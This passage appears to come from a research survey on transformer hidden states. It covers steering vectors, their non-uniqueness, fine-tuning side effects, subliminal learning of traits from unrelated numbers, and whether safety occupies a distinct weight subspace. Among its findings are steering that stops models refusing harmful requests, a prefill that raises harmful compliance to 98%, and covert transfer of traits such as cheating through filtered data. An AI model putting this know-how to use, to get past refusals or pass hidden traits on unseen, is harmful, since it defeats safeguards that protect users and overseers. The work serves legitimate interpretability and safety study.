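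*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) uses a much broader definition. For each prompt, Guda sets aside the direction of the predicted token's unembedding vector and at most 28 directions in which the hidden states of different prompts vary most. The rest, about 99% of the dimensions or more, is the "complement". Guda describes it as only weakly aligned with the output but essential to the computation.

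Scrambling the complement's direction at an early layer, while keeping its length, gave an average KL divergence of 2.8 across ten models, compared with only 0.047 for halving its length. When Guda replaced the complement at a later layer with the one from the previous generated token, every output changed by the second token.

These results provide little evidence about directions that the output layer barely reads. The complement excludes the predicted token's unembedding vector but contains most of the competing tokens' vectors, so the output layer reads much of it. Replacing nearly the whole hidden state with an outdated one would change the output in any case.

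Guda's timing results are more relevant. Scrambling the 12 directions that varied most between prompts changed the text after 1.2 tokens on average, compared with 5.6 tokens for the next 16. The second group may mainly affect later text. The delay may also occur because these directions vary less, so scrambling them is a smaller disturbance that takes longer to change a token.

### Different prompts keep different hidden states

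"The capital of France is" and "France's capital city is called" should both lead to "Paris", but a language model will almost certainly give them different last hidden states. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with probability one, the function from prompts to last hidden states is injective, meaning that it never gives two different prompts the same state.

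If a model's activation functions are smooth enough, the squared distance between its hidden states for two given prompts is a real-analytic function of its weights, which means that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero. Nikolaou and colleagues ruled out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different states. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of giving both prompts the same state. Nikolaou and colleagues also proved that gradient descent can't concentrate a spread-out distribution of weights on a set of volume zero, so the result still holds after any finite number of training steps.

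They then compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in each model they tested and found no collisions. The closest pair in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62 apart, while the threshold for a collision was 0.000001. They also recovered prompts from the hidden states at all positions of a single layer. In GPT-2 small, they recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly, taking 28 seconds on average.

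So prompts with the same next token do have different hidden states. This alone doesn't show that models use the difference, because the theorem also holds for untrained networks. It also doesn't show that the difference lies in directions the output layer doesn't read, because two prompts can share a most probable token and still differ in the probabilities of the others. If the model meets the diversity condition, any difference between two normalized last hidden states must change some probability, though the change may be too small to notice.

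The theorem limits how literally we can take the earlier example, in which one of three models with the same outputs stored nothing about whether a text was fiction. A real transformer's last hidden state almost certainly identifies the whole prompt, so that information isn't completely lost. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the hidden states for different prompts differ by much, or that a linear probe could detect the difference.

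## What does steering show about directions that outputs leave free?

Steering shows that two models with the same outputs on every ordinary input can respond differently to the same steering vector, because adding the vector can create hidden states that no input produces. Within one model, many different vectors can change behaviour in nearly the same way, so a vector that works needn't match the model's own representation of that behaviour. But the best-known evidence that many vectors work mostly reflects the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, and it doesn't show which directions the outputs leave free.

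### A unit that no ordinary input activates

Steering along a free direction at the last hidden state, after normalization, does not change the outputs. But researchers usually steer in the middle of a network, where many later layers still process the altered state.

The usual steering vector is a mean difference. To make a model write more formally, for example, a researcher subtracts its average hidden state on casual prompts from its average on formal ones. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a small example in which such a vector works through a part of the network that ordinary inputs never use. The hidden state has four coordinates, and the next layer has three units:

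first unit = max(0, 0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.5x₄ − 0.5)

second unit = max(0, x₂ − 0.5)

third unit = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

The score is the sum of the three units. The network answers A if the score is above zero and B otherwise. Each class has two ordinary hidden states, and the mean difference from B to A is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The last column of the table extends the example to a network without the third unit.

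| Hidden state | Units | Score | Score without the third unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) after steering | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) after steering | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the full network, steering changes both B answers to A. For (0, 0, 1, 0), it does so only through the third unit, which is off for all four ordinary states. The smaller network gives the same score as the full network for every ordinary state, but the same steering leaves its answer for (0, 0, 1, 0) at B. If inputs can produce only these four states, the two networks are output-equivalent, and nobody could have predicted this difference by testing their outputs.

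The effect of an unusual state may also appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third possible answer, C, which depends on the third unit and on a separate context signal. The steered state still gives A when the signal is weak, but it gives C once the signal exceeds 0.75, compared with 1.25 without steering. A researcher who tested the vector only with a weak signal would miss this effect.

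### The same effect in language models

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, created similar pairs from real language models: GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. They added units that activate only if the hidden state moves further in some direction than it does on any test prompt, so the edited models give the same answers as the originals on those prompts. The tasks were to choose between "he" and "she" after a prompt such as "The king from Paris said that", and to choose a singular or plural verb.

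They then trained a direction in each original model so that swapping the component along it between two prompts would swap the answers. When they used this direction in the edited model, at 0.2 to 4 times normal strength, it often worked through the added units. In Pythia-6.9B, those units supplied more than half of the decision margin in 62% of successful pronoun swaps and 20% of successful verb swaps. When they trained the direction on the edited model instead, the shares rose to 97% and 47%. For pronouns, the newly trained direction therefore worked mostly through the added units, even though the model already had its own mechanism for choosing pronouns.

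Because Liu and Chen built these units to respond to unusual states, the results don't show how often such units occur naturally. To look for them in unmodified models, they kept the neurons after the intervention within the range they show on ordinary prompts with the same answer, then measured how much of the decision disappeared. At most 0.2% of successful mean-difference pushes depended on activity outside that range.

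That is reassuring for ordinary steering, but in the edited models the check missed nearly all cases where every neuron stayed in its usual range and only the combination of values was unusual. It caught at most 2.6% of these cases, compared with 80% to 94% of the cases where individual neurons left their usual range. It also did not cover attention or any position except the last.

Keeping the steered state close to ordinary states doesn't solve the problem either. For pronouns, successful interventions that relied on the added units tended to be closer to ordinary states than those that used the model's own mechanism. Liu and Chen suggest that a small push can activate an added unit, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger push.

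### No prompt exactly reproduces a steered state

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, with probability one, no prompt gives a model exactly the same hidden state as steering does. They adapt the earlier proof that different prompts have different hidden states, replacing one prompt's state with a steered state. The result also holds for mean-difference vectors, which depend on the model's weights. Someone could choose a vector that matches another prompt's state at one position, but the states would almost surely differ at the next.

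An exact match is a very strict requirement because prompts form a countable set. Their hidden states are separate points in a continuous space, so almost any change to one gives a state that no prompt produces. Even adding a random vector of length 0.000000001 would do this, at least in exact arithmetic, though it would hardly affect behaviour. Mishra and colleagues do not establish how close a prompt can come to producing a steered state.

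Their experiments provide some evidence on closeness. They steered three models with at most about a billion parameters, to stop them refusing harmful requests or to give them an "evil" persona. A search that recovers prompts from ordinary hidden states failed at the first token for every steered prompt. When they instead picked the nearest token at each position, they mostly recovered the original prompt. The steered states were therefore too far from any candidate for the search to find a match, but they didn't resemble another prompt's states.

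They also placed up to 64 answered harmful requests before a new one. With more examples, the model complied more often, but its hidden states moved further from those produced by steering. Prompting and steering had a similar effect on refusals through different internal states.

The theorem is compatible with getting steered behaviour without steering. Mishra and colleagues made models start their replies with the word "Here", and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then complied with 98% of harmful requests, compared with 40% normally and 100% under steering. They measured compliance crudely, by searching the replies for set phrases, but the increase from 40% to 98% is large.

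### Adding a vector that has no effect

So far the problem has been that one vector can work through different mechanisms. The reverse can also happen, with different vectors having the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that every steering vector has infinitely many equivalents. Near a given hidden state, adding a small vector v changes the logits by approximately Jv. The matrix J has a row for each token and a column for each coordinate of the hidden state, and each entry is the rate at which that logit changes with that coordinate. If v₀ is in the null space of J, then

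J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

so v and v + v₀ have the same effect.

The algebra is correct, but it requires J to have a null space. With about 50,000 tokens and 4,000 coordinates, J could have full rank, and then only the zero vector would have no effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that J's effective rank is much lower, but a low effective rank only implies that some directions have little effect. J also varies with the text. In two dimensions, for example, if one text's logits depend only on the first coordinate and another's only on the second, each text has its own null directions, but no nonzero vector is null for both. If a steering vector has to work on many texts, any equivalent vector must work on all of them too.

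The paper tests the idea on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by adding random vectors orthogonal to each steering vector. An early version covers formality, politeness and humour, and the latest, from April 2026, covers formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. In the early version, the extra vector changed the average trait score by only 0.08 standard deviations for Qwen and 0.10 for Llama. The difference was no longer negligible in tests across different topics and genres, where it ranged from 0.21 to 0.63 standard deviations. In the latest version, it reached about 0.7 in one test.

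The early version also states that orthogonal vectors keep 95% to 100% of the steering effect. The latest version drops this figure, but it remains in the abstract on the ICLR website, under the title *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. The figure comes from a test that used the random vector alone, without v. If it measured the steering effect, a random vector would make text about as formal as a vector designed for that purpose. More plausibly, it compares total trait scores rather than changes from unsteered text, in which case two vectors that both did nothing would also score 100%.

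### Would a random vector do much anyway?

We should expect small differences in the main test even if only one direction controls a trait. In 2,048 dimensions, the size of Qwen's hidden state, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed one is typically about 1/√2048, or 0.02. Suppose exactly one direction controls formality. Adding a random vector as long as v would change the component along that direction by only about 2% of v's length, so the text's formality score would barely change. The score would also barely change if hundreds of directions controlled formality.

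In the latest version, the main test adds a vector of length only 1. If v has length 10, adding that vector turns v by less than 6 degrees.

In a separate test, using random vectors as long as v, Venkatesh and Kurapath measured how far the logits moved when they replaced v with v + v⊥, where v⊥ is the orthogonal vector. They divided this by how far the logits moved when they replaced v with an unrelated random vector. The ratio was between 0.49 and 0.90 in the early version of the paper and is about 0.71 for Qwen in the latest. They take ratios below 1 as evidence that orthogonal changes preserve the output.

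But the distances between the vectors would produce such a ratio even without a null space. The distance between v and v + v⊥ equals the length of v, while v and an unrelated random vector of the same length are about √2 times as far apart. If the model were equally sensitive in every direction, the ratio would be about 1/√2, or 0.71. The outputs weren't identical either. In the early version, the most probable next token changed in 4% to 19% of cases.

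The paper estimates the size of the null space from the covariance of hidden states, which describes how much those states vary in each direction across prompts. By this estimate, only 139 of 2,048 directions matter in Qwen and 57 of 4,096 in Llama. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they haven't verified whether the remaining directions match the null space of J.

Their logit test suggests that they don't. If only 139 directions mattered in Qwen, a random vector would have about a quarter of its length in them. Assuming v lies mostly in those directions and they all affect the logits about equally, the ratio would be about 0.25 for Qwen and 0.12 for Llama. The measured ratios are roughly three to six times as large.

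There is also no general reason for covariance and J to match, since covariance describes how ordinary states vary and J describes how the output responds to changes. The free coordinate in the three-token example can vary a lot without affecting the output. Conversely, Liu and Chen made half of their added units respond to directions in which ordinary states barely vary, and pushing a state along such a direction can change the answer.

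The linear approximation can fail at normal steering strength. In the example from Grant and colleagues, all three units are off at (0, 0, 1, 0) and stay off after any small change, so J is zero there and every vector is in its null space. Yet adding the mean-difference vector changes the answer above two thirds of its full strength. Venkatesh and Kurapath checked linearity only up to three times the normal strength and on a limited set of prompts, so results may differ with stronger steering or other texts.

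### Orthogonal vectors that each work alone

Vectors that are orthogonal to each other and each change behaviour alone are better evidence of non-uniqueness. An earlier search in Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat started from a vector that makes the model reply in code. Each new vector was then trained to produce a similar average hidden state eight layers later while staying orthogonal to all the previous ones. Several hundred of these vectors also made the model write code. On the prompt used for the comparison, the KL divergence from the model's predictions under the original vector stayed low up to about the 700th new vector.

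This shows that very different vectors can be nearly interchangeable, but it doesn't show that the model has hundreds of representations of code. The vectors may all act through one shared direction. The squared cosines between one direction and any set of orthogonal vectors sum to at most 1, so 700 orthogonal vectors can each have a cosine of 1/√700, or about 0.038, with the same direction. Many of the new vectors were about 20 units long, compared with 7 for the original, which would give each a component of about 0.76 along that direction. The new vectors that were tested at length 7 no longer produced code, which fits this explanation.

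If this explanation is right, about 4% of random vectors of length 20 should also make the model write code, because that share would have a large enough component along the direction, and this would be easy to test. Another possibility is that the nonlinear later layers produce similar states from unrelated steering vectors.

### Do steering vectors match a model's features?

In *Behavior Is Not Representation* (ICML 2026), Shukla tested whether steering vectors contain the features that represent the same concepts inside a model. The study covered 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT. Some of the concepts came from a security benchmark and the rest from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing ways of steering models and detecting concepts.

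Shukla used sparse autoencoders to split each steering vector into features and checked whether the top 20 included the feature for the vector's concept. The top 20 included it at most 0.4% of the time for every combination of method and layer, which wasn't significantly better than chance. Gradient training produced the vectors with the largest effects on behaviour, and these were almost orthogonal to the features for their concepts. Vectors computed analytically overlapped more with the autoencoders' features, but mostly with those for formatting and syntax.

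The result shows that strong steering doesn't require a vector that matches the autoencoder's feature for the concept. The model may still have a direction for the concept that the autoencoder fails to find. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) points out that autoencoders are trained on ordinary hidden states, while steering vectors are much shorter and lack components that all ordinary states share. Taking a mean difference cancels those components, and lengthening the vector doesn't restore them. The autoencoder's decomposition of a steering vector can therefore be misleading even if the vector contains the concept.

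Autoencoder features may also not be the directions that most affect the model's computation. In tests on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 1.7B, small pushes along mean-difference vectors strongly affected later layers. Pushes along autoencoder features had to be much larger, and their effects were mostly like those of pushes in random directions. These results suggest that when a steering vector doesn't match a feature, the problem could be with the feature.

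*Causality ≠ Invariance*, an ICLR 2026 paper, avoids this problem by comparing steering vectors with each other. It examines function vectors, which researchers build from the outputs of attention heads that help a model perform a task from examples. For the same concept, the vectors from open-ended questions and from multiple-choice questions were nearly orthogonal. Vectors built from a largely different set of heads, chosen because they encode a concept consistently across formats, were more stable. So the model has a fairly stable representation of these concepts, but the vectors that best drive its answers in one format don't capture it.

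## Can fine-tuning turn a hidden difference into a difference in behaviour?

Two models that give identical probabilities for every input can behave differently after the same fine-tuning. A training step on one input also changes the outputs for other inputs, by an amount that depends on the hidden states. A short calculation proves this for the last layer. The evidence from trained language models is less direct and comes mostly from subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's preferences from data that seems unrelated to them. Researchers disagree about why this happens.

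### One training step on the last layer

Write h(x) for the last hidden state of an input x, and suppose that fine-tuning changes only the unembedding. Let the target t(y) be 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. The derivative of the loss with respect to the logit of token y is then p(y | x) − t(y). That logit is the product of y's unembedding row and h(x), so one step of gradient descent with step size η changes the row by

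−η (p(y | x) − t(y)) h(x)

The model uses the same row for every other input x′, so the logit of y on x′ changes by

−η (p(y | x) − t(y)) (h(x)·h(x′))

Two output-equivalent models share the factor p(y | x) − t(y). They need not share the inner product h(x)·h(x′).

One example is a model that answers "yes" or "no" using a single logit, which it computes with the readout vector w = (1, −1, 0). The probability of "yes" is 1 / (1 + e^(−logit)). The table compares three versions of the model on two inputs, a and b. The versions differ only in the third coordinate of the hidden representation, which has zero weight in w, so all three start with a probability of 0.73 for "yes" on a and 0.27 on b. Each then takes one training step of size 1 towards "no" on input a.

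| Model | h(a) | h(b) | h(a)·h(b) | "Yes" on a after the step | "Yes" on b after the step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| Q | (1, 0, 2) | (0, 1, 2) | 4 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| R | (1, 0, 2) | (0, 1, −2) | −4 | 0.07 | 0.87 |

The step subtracts 0.73·h(a) from w. In P, w becomes (0.27, −1, 0), and the answer on b doesn't change. In Q and R, w becomes (0.27, −1, −1.46), so the output now depends on the third coordinate. Training towards "no" on a therefore makes the answer on b almost certainly "no" in Q and likely "yes" in R.

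Part of the gap arises because h(a) is longer in Q and R than in P, so the same step size changes their answer on a by more. But a smaller step wouldn't remove the difference. When a is the only training example, each unit of change in its logit changes the logit on b by (h(a)·h(b)) / (h(a)·h(a)), which is 0 in P, 0.8 in Q and −0.8 in R. If training stops in all three models when the probability of "yes" on a reaches 0.57, the probability of "yes" on b is 0.27 in P, 0.17 in Q and 0.40 in R.

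A change of coordinates can also affect fine-tuning. If we replace every h with Dh and adjust the unembedding to match, the inner product becomes h(x)ᵀDᵀDh(x′). This equals the old one for all hidden states only if DᵀD is the identity matrix, meaning D is a rotation or a reflection. Stretching all coordinates equally multiplies every inner product by the same number, so a different step size can compensate, but it can't compensate for stretching only one coordinate. With the tenfold stretch from the first section, the inner product of (2, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 0) goes from 4 to 202, while that of (0, 1, 0) and (0, 2, 0) stays at 2. So even under the diversity condition, where only linear differences remain, equal outputs don't guarantee equal responses to fine-tuning.

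In the linear networks that Braun and colleagues studied, all minimum-norm solutions within one family have the same inner products between their hidden representations of the training inputs. These networks would therefore respond alike after fine-tuning their last layer on some of those inputs and testing them on the others. Networks from the general family could respond in almost any way.

### When training changes every layer

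Fine-tuning usually changes the earlier layers as well. Let J(x) be the matrix of rates at which each logit on x changes with each weight in the network. For a small step, the logits on x′ change by approximately

−η J(x′) J(x)ᵀ (p − t)

where p and t are the lists of probabilities and targets for x. The last layer contributes the inner product of the hidden states, and every other layer adds a term of its own. Equal outputs don't determine these terms either. A compensated rotation still makes no difference under plain gradient descent, but it can under Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, because Adam sets a separate step size for each weight.

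Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, turn this into a lower bound on how much fine-tuning must change outputs that nobody meant to change. Consider all the weight changes of length 1 that are combinations of the gradients on the fine-tuning examples. For each, compute the average squared change it causes in the outputs on some other set of inputs, and call the smallest of these averages γ². If the model is smooth enough and fine-tuning moves the weights only a little, the unintended change is at least

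c · (γ · r / s)²

where c is a constant, r is the size of the errors that fine-tuning has to correct, and s is the largest factor by which a small weight change can move the outputs on the fine-tuning examples. With a as the training example and b as the other input, γ² is 0 in model P and 3.2 in model Q.

The bound already assumes small weight changes, so keeping the weights close to their original values doesn't prevent side effects. In experiments with linear and simple nonlinear models, side effects tracked this overlap rather than the distance between the inputs. The theorem covers squared error rather than the usual language-model loss, and it gets weaker as the number of examples grows. Awasthi and colleagues offer it as a plausible explanation for cases such as a model that learned archaic bird names and then adopted a 19th-century persona on other topics.

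### Learning a trait from unrelated numbers

Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning in 2025. In their main experiment, they told a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed everything except the numbers from its output, then fine-tuned a student, a fresh copy of the same model, on those numbers. The student then named owls as its favourite animal more often.

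The effect can be very large. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, repeated the experiment with cats in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The original model named the cat as its favourite animal in 3.1% of answers, a student of an ordinary teacher did so in 2.9%, and a student of the teacher with a preference for cats did so in 91.1%. More complicated behaviour can transfer too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), students trained on number sequences learned to answer in French after a female name and to cheat in a chess game, though they never did as well as their teachers.

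Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about why a shared starting point helps. Suppose that teacher and student both start with weights θ₀, and that the teacher takes one small gradient step d to reduce some loss L, such as a loss that rewards loving owls. The student then takes one step to imitate the teacher's outputs on an arbitrary input x. For squared error, the argument has three steps:

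1. The teacher's outputs on x differ from the student's by approximately J(x)d.
2. The student's step is therefore approximately s = ηJ(x)ᵀJ(x)d.
3. The product s·d equals η times the squared length of J(x)d, so it can't be negative.

Since d points in the direction that reduces L fastest, to a first approximation the student's step doesn't increase L, and it reduces L whenever the teacher's step changed any output on x. This holds even if x has nothing to do with owls. If the student and teacher started from different weights, however, the difference between their outputs would mostly reflect that, and step 1 would fail.

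### Recognizing digits without seeing any

The theorem covers only one small step. Cloud and colleagues also ran a longer experiment with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated it with 100 random seeds in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. The network has ten logits for the digits and three extra logits with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to classify digits with a loss that ignores the extra logits. The student starts from the teacher's initial weights and learns to match only the teacher's extra logits, on images of random noise.

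The students never saw a digit or a label, but they classified 55% of test digits correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing. At each training step, Kitkana and Arora compared the direction that best matched the extra logits with the direction that would best improve digit classification. The cosine between the two averaged 0.0075, but it was positive in 78% of steps. When they removed the shared component from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, but the students still matched the extra logits just as closely.

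The two groups of students matched the same three outputs about equally well on the same kind of noise, but only one group could recognize digits. Anyone who tested only those three outputs would have missed this difference.

Li and colleagues found that, in a network with one hidden layer, students reached 75% accuracy when they shared the teacher's starting weights and 9.5% when they did not. Training only the shared hidden layer gave 73%, while training only the output layer for the extra logits left accuracy at 8%, the same as without training. The first output layer affected the second only through the hidden states that both take as input. Accuracy also rose sharply as the number of extra logits went from one to ten, which makes sense because each logit depends on only one direction of the hidden state.

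### Why this evidence is indirect

Subliminal learning shows that the effect of training data depends on the internal state of the model that learns from it. It doesn't isolate a hidden difference between models with the same outputs, because students with different starting weights also have different outputs before training. The teacher's trait isn't hidden either, since a question about its favourite animal reveals it, and the instruction changes the probabilities the teacher gives to numbers. The older experiments more closely match the calculation above, because researchers rescaled a network's weights without changing its function, and this changed its later training. But those experiments don't concern traits in language models.

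An experiment by Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, comes somewhat closer. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. The noise didn't significantly change which animals the model preferred, but it made subliminal learning 1.9 times as strong in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as strong in Llama 3.1 8B. However, the noise probably changed other outputs. And because teacher and student both had the noise, the experiment doesn't show whether it made the model better at transmitting a preference or at acquiring one.

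Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, separated these two abilities by pairing teachers and students from different stages of a model's training. Number sequences from a teacher based on Pythia-160M after 85,000 steps had more effect on later versions of the model than on the 85,000-step version. Teachers fine-tuned from early versions had an almost perfect preference for the animal they were trained to prefer, but passed on very little of it. The strength of a model's preference is therefore a poor guide to how much another copy will learn from its numbers, at least across stages of training.

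### Does the student learn a steering vector?

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose that the instruction to love cats acts like a steering vector in the teacher, and that the student learns a similar vector. A vector for cats changes what a model says about animals, but it also affects which numbers the model picks, in a way that depends on the particular model. Filtering removes mentions of cats but leaves these side effects. A student that shares the teacher's internal structure can reproduce them by learning the vector, which also gives it the preference for cats.

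The instruction shifted the teacher's hidden states, and fine-tuning shifted the student's. The cosine between the two average shifts rose steadily during training, but it stayed around 0.1 for students of an ordinary teacher. Undoing the student's shift along its own vector removed more than half of the learned preference. Removing the teacher's vector while the teacher generated the numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer. Across 16 animals, students tended to learn a preference better when its vector worked better for steering (a correlation of 0.75).

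Several other experiments support parts of this account:

- In *Beyond Owls*, students learned to imitate a small random network from unrelated data, and a tuned steering vector matched their performance on new inputs.
- Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, steered models with the shift caused by the teacher's instruction. The effects correlated with what students learned in all 12 Qwen2.5 settings they tested, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.81.
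- Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, trained 56 students of a vision-language model on numbers alone. In 53 of them, the hidden states for unrelated images moved towards those for images of the teacher's trait. Adding one constant vector to the original model produced about twice the shift seen in the students.

Students often learn something broader than the preference in the instruction. A teacher that loved emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". Zhao and Zhong found that some other trait gained more than the teacher's own in 75% of 900 cases. The teacher's trait still came first more often than chance would predict, since a random ranking of the 30 candidate traits would put another trait first about 97% of the time. Amjith and colleagues found that students of a cat-hating teacher named cats as an animal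 they loved in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of a cat-loving teacher and 8% for the original model. The cat-hating teacher's students seem to have learned the topic of cats but not the teacher's opinion of them.

The main evidence against the account comes from Hadley and Gultepe. When the teacher had a steering vector, the student's hidden states shifted along that vector, mainly at the layer where the team had applied it. When the teacher instead had a written instruction, the student acquired the preference without a comparable shift. A steering vector trained directly on the instructed teacher's numbers also did not transfer the preference.

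The first of these results doesn't necessarily contradict Blank and colleagues, because the two teams used different reference vectors. Blank's team measured the shift caused by the instruction itself, while Hadley and Gultepe used the difference between prompts about the chosen animal and prompts about other animals. The failure to train a vector on the data is harder to reconcile with Blank's results, but the teams ran their main experiments on different models, and Hadley and Gultepe tried the vector at only one layer in each of their models.

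Tang and colleagues also found that traits with effective steering vectors transferred better, but the link disappeared once they accounted for the strength of the teacher's preference. A strong preference might cause both the effective steering vector and the better transfer.

### Is it an artefact of LoRA?

Most of these students learned through LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights W₀ unchanged and trains a small addition:

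W = W₀ + (α / r) BA

B and A are narrow matrices, α sets the size of the addition, and the rank r limits how many independent directions it can have. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that transfer in Qwen2.5-7B rose and then fell as the rank increased. It peaked at rank 8 for cats and at rank 64 for eagles, owls and wolves, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights.

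The effect also depended heavily on the system prompt, the instructions that precede the conversation. The original model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers. The table shows how often students named them after training and testing with different system prompts. The default prompt introduces the model as Qwen, and the other introduces it as ChatGPT.

| Prompt in training | LoRA rank | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt | Tested with empty prompt |
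| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | 32 | 50.4% | 19.9% | 12.9% |
| ChatGPT | 8 | 0.9% | 97.9% | 13.0% |

A test with the wrong prompt could therefore miss almost the whole effect. Nief and colleagues restored most of the preference for cats and eagles by switching on the LoRA addition only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt. At ranks below 64, one direction of the addition was enough to produce most of the effect. Both findings suggest that the student learns a simple change, which fits the steering account reasonably well, but the change may need a particular context to take effect.

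Blank and colleagues also found no transfer when they trained all the weights, or when they used plain gradient descent instead of Adam. They traced the failure without Adam to a small share of LoRA weights whose very large gradients dominated the updates. But Tang and colleagues got transfer in Pythia-160M while training all the weights with plain stochastic gradient descent, at a much higher learning rate than Adam needs. So transfer requires neither LoRA nor Adam. Experiments on small digit networks had already shown this for LoRA, though those networks are very different from language models.

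"Artefact" is probably too strong a word. LoRA seems to make subliminal learning easier to produce in models with several billion parameters, perhaps because a low-rank addition favours simple shifts of the hidden state. Pythia-160M is much smaller, and its strongest results across models came after long training that also made it worse at predicting text. Full fine-tuning of a larger model, with a wide search over learning rates, would be more informative than either of the two failures.

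### Which parts of the data carry the trait?

Another explanation, based on the data, attributes the effect to divergence tokens, the rare positions where teachers with different preferences would choose different numbers. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) partly supports this. Training on the most influential tenth of tokens did not transfer a preference if that tenth contained no divergence tokens, but the explanation worked less well for OLMo models.

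Tang and colleagues drew numbers at random with the same frequencies as the teacher's, which destroys any pattern in their order. These sequences retained 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo. Earlier tests on larger models had found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect. Apparently, either the frequencies or the order of the numbers can be enough for transfer, depending on the model.

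These explanations and the steering account concern different questions, so several can be true at once. For example, some numbers may contain most of the signal, the student may learn a shift in its hidden states, and the gradient calculation may explain why that shift affects answers about animals.

### Must teacher and student start from the same weights?

The digit experiments suggest that the teacher and student must share a starting point, and Li and colleagues call this a strict prerequisite. Tang and colleagues found otherwise in language models. They compared students of biased teachers with control students and counted the runs in which the target animal became more probable than in any control.

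| Teacher and student (Pythia-160M) | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer between these models doesn't require shared starting weights, but they help a lot. The pattern is less clear in OLMo, where the median gain was 9.6 points within the same model, 2.1 points for models that shared only their starting weights, and 2.5 points for models that shared neither starting weights nor training data. The weak transfer between separately trained models may occur because such models develop similar inner products anyway, which would spread the effects of a training step in similar ways.

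When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead of its sampled text, pairs of different models did about as well as copies of the same model. But those probabilities include the ones for animal names, which means much of the signal isn't hidden. Tang and colleagues also used a version of the loss that included only the teacher's most probable tokens. When they left the animal names out of it, transfer between copies of the same model fell sharply, and transfer from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M almost disappeared.

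### Safety doesn't have its own subspace

If one hidden direction controlled whether a model was safe, developers could protect it during fine-tuning and let everything else change. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested a broader version of this idea on five Llama and Qwen models. The researchers compared each model's weights before and after safety training and took the directions of largest change as the candidate safety subspace.

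They then fine-tuned the models on mathematics problems or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of each weight change that lay in the candidate subspace. Keeping these directions rather than random ones made the mathematics models more accurate and the models trained on harmful answers more harmful.

Next, the team mixed harmful examples into the mathematics data, making up 20% of the total. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, this training raised accuracy from 47% to 60% and the harmfulness score from 1.55 to 2.16 on a scale from 1 to 5. Across the models, removing the candidate directions from the weight change lowered both harmfulness and accuracy. Removing random directions lowered harmfulness at a similar rate and accuracy more slowly, so filtering out the candidate directions had no advantage as a safety measure.

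A direct comparison of the weight changes also suggested that safety has no subspace of its own. If it had one, safety training and harmful fine-tuning should both change it, in opposite directions. But the weight changes from harmful fine-tuning overlapped most with those from fine-tuning on mathematics. The hidden states showed no clear separation either. Those from two sets of harmful prompts didn't always overlap more with each other than with those from mathematics problems.

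This is good evidence against a separate region for safety, but weaker evidence against a single influential direction. The comparisons use enough directions to capture a chosen share of the total change, and one direction contributes little to that total even if it strongly affects behaviour. Other researchers have found a single direction that largely controls whether a model refuses a request. Such a direction can still carry information about ordinary tasks, or shift when fine-tuning changes the layers that produce it.

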